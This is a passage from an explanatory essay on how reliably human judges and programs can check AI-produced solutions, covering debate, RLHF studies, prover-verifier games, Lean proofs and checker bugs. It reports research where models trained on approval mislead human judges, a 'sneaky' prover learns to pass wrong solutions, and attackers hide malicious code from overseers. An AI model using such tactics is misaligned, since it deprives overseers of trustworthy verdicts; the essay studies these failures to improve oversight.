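*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate had the highest success rate. That rate, 51.7%, is far above the rates for the other games but barely better than guessing. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who guesses will be right in half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. The figures are also extrapolated from games between AI models, so they don't show how often a human overseer would succeed.

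The trends within the games are more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In the game with malicious code, the attackers' success rose faster with ability than the overseers' did. Stronger attackers were more likely to write malicious code that worked, but they were no better at hiding it when it did.

Engels and colleagues also tested their method on a small combinatorial game, without a human judge. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds next, the player can add the number that makes the two moves sum to five. The models wrote programs to play the game, and once a model was capable enough to find this strategy, being more capable didn't help.

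Checking a small cover also takes only a limited amount of skill. A person who can check five links without a mistake will correctly judge a cover of the pentagon, however capable the system that proposed it. There is no such limit when an overseer relies on an opponent to refute a claim that a cover of a large network is the smallest. The stronger the solver is compared with the opponent, the more likely it is that a better cover exists that only the solver could find.

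## How much a human judge's approval tells about a solution

Whether a judge has heard a debate, read a critique or checked every constraint alone, the result is a verdict. The chance that an approved solution is correct depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the share of correct solutions among those the judge sees.
- *t* is the rate at which the judge approves correct solutions.
- *f* is the false acceptance rate, at which the judge approves wrong ones. (For single constraints, *f* stood for the false alarm rate.)

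The chance is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a judge sees 100 solutions, 30 of them correct, and approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 27 correct solutions and 7 wrong ones, so an approved solution has a 79% chance of being correct. If the judge instead approves 30% of the wrong solutions, 21 wrong ones get through and the chance falls to 56%.

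If *t* and *f* are equal, approval carries no information. This can happen when a solver claims that a cover is the smallest and the judge checks only that it is valid. The judge will approve every valid cover, whatever its size.

Approval is also weaker evidence on hard puzzles, because fewer of the proposed solutions are correct. With *p* at 5% and the original rates, an approved solution is correct only 32% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a verifier that screens a model's answers to math problems. Human experts rechecked answers that the verifier had passed. They found 28% wrong on the problems where the model had needed the fewest attempts and 49% wrong where it had needed the most. A solver that keeps submitting until the judge makes a mistake can get approval even on a puzzle with no valid solution.

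### Selection by approval

The false acceptance rate depends on what the wrong solutions look like as well as on the judge, and wrong solutions change when people choose or train solvers by human approval.

Suppose a program claims that its tours are within 5% of the shortest possible length, and a judge who goes by appearance approves any tour without crossings. The program draws 100 tours, of which 30 meet the claim. The judge approves 27 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70, so 79% of the approved tours are within 5% of the shortest.

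The programmer notices the rejections and makes the program uncross its lines. This shortens some tours, bringing 5 of the 70 long ones within the limit. The judge now approves all 100 tours, but only 35 are short enough. Although the program has improved slightly, the chance that an approved tour is short enough has fallen from 79% to 35%.

The programmer didn't need to intend this. Crossings helped the judge only while most long tours had them. Training on approval can have the same effect automatically, because it reinforces whatever the judge likes, whether the solution is right or wrong.

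Choosing among finished solutions is less harmful than training. Suppose a solver makes five independent attempts at each puzzle, with the original rates, and submits one the judge would approve, if any. About 70% of the submitted solutions are then correct, up from 30%, and an approved one is still correct 79% of the time. But *f* among the submitted solutions has risen from 10% to about 60%. The final approval adds little information because the judge's preferences already influenced which solutions were submitted.

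### Judges of models trained on approval

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect human judgments of a model's outputs, train a separate reward model to predict them, and then train the original model to get high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained this way.

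In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. The model had chosen between two possible answers and argued for its choice. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions, and the judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

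For the questions about texts, Wen and colleagues tried a reward model made for the task and a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, as an automatic substitute for human approval.

| Task | False acceptance, before and after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
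| Questions, general reward | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

After the model's training, people approved more of its answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of individual judges, depending on the task, became less accurate. Less effort doesn't explain the decline, because the judges used the full three minutes on the texts before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds instead of 540).

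If 30% of programs are correct and judges approve 90% of the correct ones, the rise in false acceptance on programming would lower the chance that an approved program is correct from 57% to 45%. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of predicted approval. Those models gave more correct answers, and false acceptance rose much less.

These were small models even in 2024, and the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique presented at a 2026 conference. They found that the reward models scored answers about a story without seeing the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the right answer. The training could therefore reward answers that sounded right, but it had little chance to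 reward correct ones. In about a third of the programming cases, the model saw only part of the problem description.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original study greatly exaggerates the effect. They report that Wen's team considers the limited information a deliberate part of the design, since human evaluators often have limited information too.

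The judges did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique doesn't dispute that. But it undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would have produced those answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how *f* would change with the repaired training.

The reliability of approval also depends on *p*, the solver's accuracy. If *p* is 49% and the judge approves 90% of correct answers (*t*) and 41% of wrong ones (*f*), an approved answer is correct 68% of the time. If training raises *p* to 72% and *t* stays the same, that chance rises to 78% even if *f* goes up to 65%. Training on approval therefore makes approval less reliable only if *f* rises by more than the gain in *p* can offset.

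### Training for legibility

People can also get worse at judging solutions when training ignores their opinion entirely. In 2024 experiments, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became harder to judge. People made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from a less optimized model, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

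In the main human experiment, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. Correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, so the judges' expected accuracy was (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2. Lower accuracy could therefore mean that people rejected more correct solutions, approved more incorrect ones, or both.

To remedy this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check, in a setup called a *prover-verifier game*. The stronger model, the prover, is rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. In each round, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, so a feature that wrong solutions can easily copy stops being a useful sign of correctness.

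People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training, although the prover now solved more problems. The method achieved about half the performance gain of training only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost performance a *legibility tax*.

This is direct evidence that training for legibility can help human judges, but only when the solver is trained to be helpful. In an earlier pilot, ten people became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. That result is weak because they saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have become tired or more skilled. The method also needs problems with known answers, and its results depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. Training became unstable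 when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to be easy to check while keeping the answer. On 1,024 math problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a single model trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs got 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small models, and they suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution.

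The translations were not tested with people, so it isn't known whether they improve human judgment. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses AI models in place of human readers, and measures whether a weaker model can successfully continue a stronger model's partial reasoning.

Two newer experiments did test human readers, but they changed how solutions were presented instead of training a model to write legible ones. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students judge solutions to grade-school math problems. Students who saw ordinary text judged correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for those who could step through a diagram of the same reasoning.

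Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The results therefore constrain *f* fairly well but *t* very little. For any value of *t*, *f* must have been between 18% and 29% with text and between 5% and 16% with the diagram. Students who used the diagram also found the exact faulty step more often (85.2% compared with 66.1%), which a habit of rejecting everything wouldn't explain.

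Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found no such improvement. Eighty people each judged four solutions, two right and two wrong. Some read ordinary solutions, while others read solutions divided into self-contained steps that they could check separately. The second group rated the solutions more useful and easier to work with, but judged 62% of them correctly, compared with 68% for the first group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The divided solutions were about three times as long, which may have canceled out the benefit of clearer structure. A reader's feeling that a solution is easy to check is therefore a poor substitute for measuring *t* and *f*.

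### More time

The time limits in the 2024 experiments were tight, and people might have judged well with more time. This is plausible for the questions about texts, where the judges used all the time they had. The correct answers in that test came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues tested different time limits on the same solutions, so their results don't show how much extra time would help. Letting judges take longer isn't always enough. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit, yet students spent only about 65 seconds on each text solution and approved at least 18% of the wrong ones. Students who used the diagram made fewer mistakes in slightly less time.

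More time should help most when the judge has a definite procedure to finish, such as measuring the lines of a tour.

### Spot checks against known answers

Planting faulty solutions may help reviewers notice rare faults. If the organizers plant correct solutions too, they can also estimate *t* and *f* from the judge's verdicts. An ordinary spot check, in which a developer judges whether a few outputs seem right, can't provide these estimates because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a developer can be misled in the same way as the evaluators.

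In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, so *f* was about 56% and *t* about 90%. If 90% of an AI system's assessments were correct, an approved one would be correct about 94% of the time. If only 30% were correct, the figure would be 41%, so these experts would be adequate for checking some systems but nearly useless for others.

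A useful estimate of *f* requires many test items. If a judge approves 5 of 50 planted wrong solutions, the true *f* could plausibly be from about 2% to 18%. With *p* at 30% and *t* at 90%, the chance that an approved solution is correct would then be between 68% and 95%.

The planted solutions must also resemble the solver's current mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, testing judges on wrong programs from the untrained model would have given an *f* of about 30%, but *f* was already 48% for the trained model. Organizers therefore need new test items after each round of training, and somebody has to establish the right answers by a more reliable method than the judges'.

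Organizers can also use questions with known answers to choose judges. Wen and colleagues started with 45 people for the questions about texts and kept 35 after a training round of ten examples, removing those who were very inaccurate or blindly agreed with the model. The remaining judges still approved at least 41% of the wrong answers, so screening on a few items did not guarantee reliability.

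Judges may improve if they learn the right answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who got feedback after each answer correctly identified the AI-generated text 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people without feedback. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, presumably because they trusted a misleading cue, but nobody with feedback was. The result shows that feedback can correct bad cues, but the task was to recognize AI writing, so it doesn't show that feedback would lower *f* on puzzles.

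If *f* is hard to reduce, organizers can try to raise *p* by removing wrong solutions before the judge sees them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI system that does this for mathematics while trying to keep the valid solutions. Such a filter makes approval more reliable only if it removes wrong solutions that the judge would have approved. Suppose it removes 56 of the 70 wrong solutions in the original example and none of the 30 correct ones. If the judge still approves 10% of the remaining wrong ones, an approved solution will be correct 95% of the time. But if the filter removes only solutions that the judge would have rejected, the judge will still approve the same 7 wrong ones, and the figure will stay at 79%.

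## What people must still check when a program does the checking

For a puzzle with exact rules, a short program can recognize every wrong solution. It is as reliable on the last constraint as on the first, however rare the faults are. A person would need twelve and a half hours to check Fortnow's group of 300 Facebook friends, while a laptop needs a fraction of a second. The error rates of human checkers may therefore seem irrelevant for formally stated puzzles, because nobody has to rely on people to check the solutions.

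A program can check whether an answer is valid by testing it against the constraints, but checking whether it is optimal takes more than that. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether AI models can write programs to solve combinatorial puzzles. For some types of puzzle, a grading program checks each answer against the constraints. For optimization puzzles, it compares the answer with the output of a reference solver. The researchers checked all 24 reference solvers by hand, since a mistake in one of them would make the grading wrong.

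A checking program can also approve a wrong answer if its input is wrong. Suppose somebody types in the pentagon's links but leaves out DE. For the remaining four links, {A, C} is a valid cover, and it is optimal because AB and CD share no corner. The program will approve it, but guards at only A and C would leave the corridor from D to E unwatched. Rerunning the program, or running a second one on the same input, won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare the list of links with the building.

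### Disks and moats

A solver can sometimes produce a proof that a solution is optimal, which a program can then check. The University of Waterloo's guide to the traveling salesman problem explains a geometric method that Michael Jünger and William Pulleyblank described. Each city is the center of a disk, and no two disks overlap. A tour must travel at least the radius of a disk to reach the city at its center, and the same distance again to leave. Because the disks don't overlap, these stretches are separate, so every tour is at least twice as long as the sum of the radii.

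Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Disks of radius 0.5 centered on the cities touch but don't overlap, so every tour is at least twice the sum of their radii, which is 4. The outline of the square is a tour of length 4, so no tour is shorter.

To get the best bound, the solver makes 2(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) as large as possible while keeping *r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ no greater than the distance between cities *i* and *j*. Computers can easily do this for a thousand cities. Any set of radii that meets this condition for every pair gives a true bound, so a checker doesn't have to repeat the search. A thousand cities have about 500,000 pairs, which a program can check easily but are far too many for a person to check by hand.

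The best disks often give a bound well below the length of the shortest tour. For the 4-by-3 rectangle with an inner point at (1,1), the shortest tour is 14.58 long, but no set of disks gives a bound above 12.65. This is because the disk argument uses only the fact that a tour attaches two lines to every city. A triangle through the three cities on the left, plus a trip back and forth between the two on the right, also does this, and its total length is 12.65.

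Unlike that arrangement, a tour has to cross the gap between the two groups at least twice. Jünger and Pulleyblank therefore add a *moat*, a band around one group of cities that doesn't overlap any disk. Crossing it twice adds at least twice its width to the tour. In this example, a moat around the two right-hand cities is enough:

| Part of the proof | Size |
|---|---|
| Radius at (0,0) | 1.089 |
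| Radius at (4,0) | 1.874 |
| Radius at (4,3) | 1.126 |
| Radius at (0,3) | 1.911 |
| Radius at (1,1) | 0.325 |
| Width of the moat | 0.963 |

These numbers add up to 7.288, so every tour has a length of at least 14.576. The tour that bends the bottom side inward is less than a thousandth longer than that. The nearest-neighbor calculation had proved only that this tour was at most 12% too long. To check the new bound, a person confirms that each of the ten distances between cities is at least the sum of the radii at its ends, plus the width of the moat if the line crosses it. From (4,0) to (1,1), for example, the sum is 1.874 + 0.963 + 0.325 = 3.162, just under the distance of √10.

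On other layouts, even the best disks and moats may leave a gap between the bound and the length of the shortest tour. Closing it can take a lot of computation, since nobody knows a short certificate that works for every instance. Solvers commonly divide the tours into those that use a certain line and those that don't, and find a bound for each group. If a bound is still too low, the solver divides that group again, and the number of groups can grow exponentially.

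### Proofs that no solution exists

Programs that solve 3-SAT and similar puzzles can also supply a proof when the answer is "no". Take the four conditions "*p* or *q*", "*p* or not *q*", "not *p* or *q*" and "not *p* or not *q*". The first two can both hold only if *p* is true, and the last two only if *p* is false. The proof consists of these two deductions and the contradiction between them. A checking program confirms each deduction separately, without information about how the solver found it.

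In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this kind of proof to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². They asked whether one can color the numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Such a coloring exists for *n* = 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colors proves it. To prove that none exists for *n* = 7,825, the solver split the problem into about a million cases and refuted each one, which produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

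Such proofs can be enormous partly because each deduction is so simple. Anyone can see that eleven letters don't fit into ten boxes that hold one each, because eleven is more than ten. A proof that only combines conditions in pairs can't use this counting argument and has to cover the possible arrangements instead. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps in such a proof must grow exponentially with the number of boxes. More powerful rules allow a short proof.

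### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians now rely on programs to check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a *formal proof*, a computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems, and a small program called the kernel checks whether a proof is valid. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

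On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, reading it would take more than six months without a break. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day. According to Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certification rests on four findings:

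1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof fills 61.6 gigabytes in the form that checkers read, and that the fastest checker accepted it in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads.

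Programs did nearly all of this, but only people could judge whether the formal statement is correct. It takes two lines in Mathlib. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Textbooks don't mention the exception for 1, because the zeta function has no value there. Functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the library assigns one that has no mathematical meaning. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had chosen the wording to make this proof work.

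### Can the checker be wrong?

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and so did nanoda, an independent checker.

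Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of a second checker, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, defends the practice. He explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. An up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the proof. Still, two checkers that each fail rarely and independently are safe only against ordinary mistakes, because somebody can deliberately search for one of the rare false proofs that both accept.

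AI systems are good at finding such places. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a burst of newly discovered bugs in proof checkers, but has not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. Breitner's response was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, adds that a compiler bug could still cause a wrong result. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

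Alpöge found the Riemann proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Claude also wrote most of con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and helped Sutherland run the checks on the proof. This overlap would be worrying if the verdict depended on Claude's judgment. But Lean's kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and checkers written by other programmers also accepted the Riemann proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

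### Does the statement say what was meant?

The kernel can't detect a wrong statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

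People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If somebody excluded zero but wrote *n* = 4 instead of *n* ≥ 3, the code would state only the case that Fermat proved in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept a proof of it, and only a reader who compared the statement with the real theorem would notice the difference.

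The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for such readers, because experts had already checked Mathlib's definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To confirm that the statement is right, a person would have to read around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have read them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If an error in them left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But if a definition let in too much, the theorem would be weaker but still true, so the proof doesn't rule out that kind of error.

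Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers and published Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of these cases, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

People must also check the written proof separately. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper. A valid Lean proof establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that a written argument taking a different route is correct. The paper also argues that no algorithm can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than deciding whether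 a program halts. Like NP-hardness, this is a worst-case result, and an expert can still read the two lines that state the Riemann hypothesis.

### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Their own system, an AI agent that could revise its work using Lean's error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the improvement in the share that compiled, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled had the wrong meaning. This resembles training on human approval, because an agent that revises until its code compiles has no particular reason to preserve the meaning. Newer models do much better. One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations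 by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5.

In *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), a pilot study of graduate-level analysis found that 19% of one system's translations changed the meaning in some way. One example in the paper is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The English sentence omits the condition that the set must contain at least one point, but a correct formal version has to include it, so a word-for-word translation is wrong.

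In Sayeedi and colleagues' study, an AI model rewrote standard puzzles as unfamiliar stories that were meant to keep the task the same. An automatic filter ran the reference solver on each rewrite's examples, required another AI model to solve the new version, and had a third model score how faithful the rewrite was. Three undergraduates with experience in programming contests then compared 480 of the approved rewrites with the originals. By majority vote, they found that 20 (4.2%) changed the task or introduced an error.

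The researchers removed those 20, but the benchmark has 2,114 statements, and nobody compared the others with their originals in this way. If the same rate applies to them, about 70 are still unfaithful. The true number could be higher, because the annotators may have missed subtle changes. Comparing two versions of a story doesn't break down into small tests, and a missing condition is harder to notice than a wrong one.

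### When workers overrule the software

Companies that use optimization software to plan routes or pack boxes face a similar difficulty. The software solves the problem it was given, and a worker decides whether to follow the solution. When the worker overrides it, the worker may have misjudged a good plan, or the problem may have left something out.

Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, studied a year of deliveries by a large soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States. Crews received a computed route at the start of the day. According to a summary from MIT, crews deviated from the plan on about one route in four, with a significant effect on distance, and skipped more than 60% of the planned legs on these routes. They were more likely to deviate and lengthen the route when they had more customers to visit. But the researchers measured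 the effect in straight-line distance, so a detour around a traffic jam would count as a loss.

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) compares couriers' routes for 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai with the fastest routes it computed. Couriers chose the best next stop 47% of the time overall, 65% of the time with two packages left, and less than 30% of the time with 14 or more. They strongly preferred nearby stops and also favored stops on the convex hull of the remaining ones, as people often do when they draw tours. The predicted travel time of their routes exceeded the optimum by a median of 54% and a mean of 91%.

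These figures probably exaggerate the couriers' mistakes. The researchers didn't know what navigation software the couriers had, so the couriers may never have seen the routes they supposedly rejected. The computed routes also minimize only travel time. Actual times were far above the predictions, and the researchers infer from this that the couriers didn't have better information about traffic, but they could still have had better information about customers.

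Couriers often have such information. Arikan and Witt, in *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post*, say that experienced couriers know where to park, when to visit certain businesses and which neighbors will take a parcel. A plan that ignores these facts can be impractical even if it is mathematically optimal. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) found that drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, left the recommended route for reasons including unfamiliar roads and app information that didn't match what they saw.

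Both kinds of override occurred in Alibaba's warehouses, where workers follow software instructions on which items to put in which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed them down overall. Some packers had information the software lacked and had a better solution. Others couldn't or wouldn't carry out a complicated packing exactly as instructed, and often used a larger box instead.

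Sun and colleagues then changed the software to predict when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box and to adjust its instructions in advance. In a randomized experiment, the change reduced the rate of switching for these packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. The original plans had met the formal goal of using box space well, but they did not account for how hard the packing would be for a person.

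An override alone doesn't show whether the worker or the software was right. If a courier explains that a shop opens at ten, a planner can add this as a constraint, and the program can find and check a new route. But Arikan and Witt warn that couriers' knowledge is almost impossible to collect and keep up to date.
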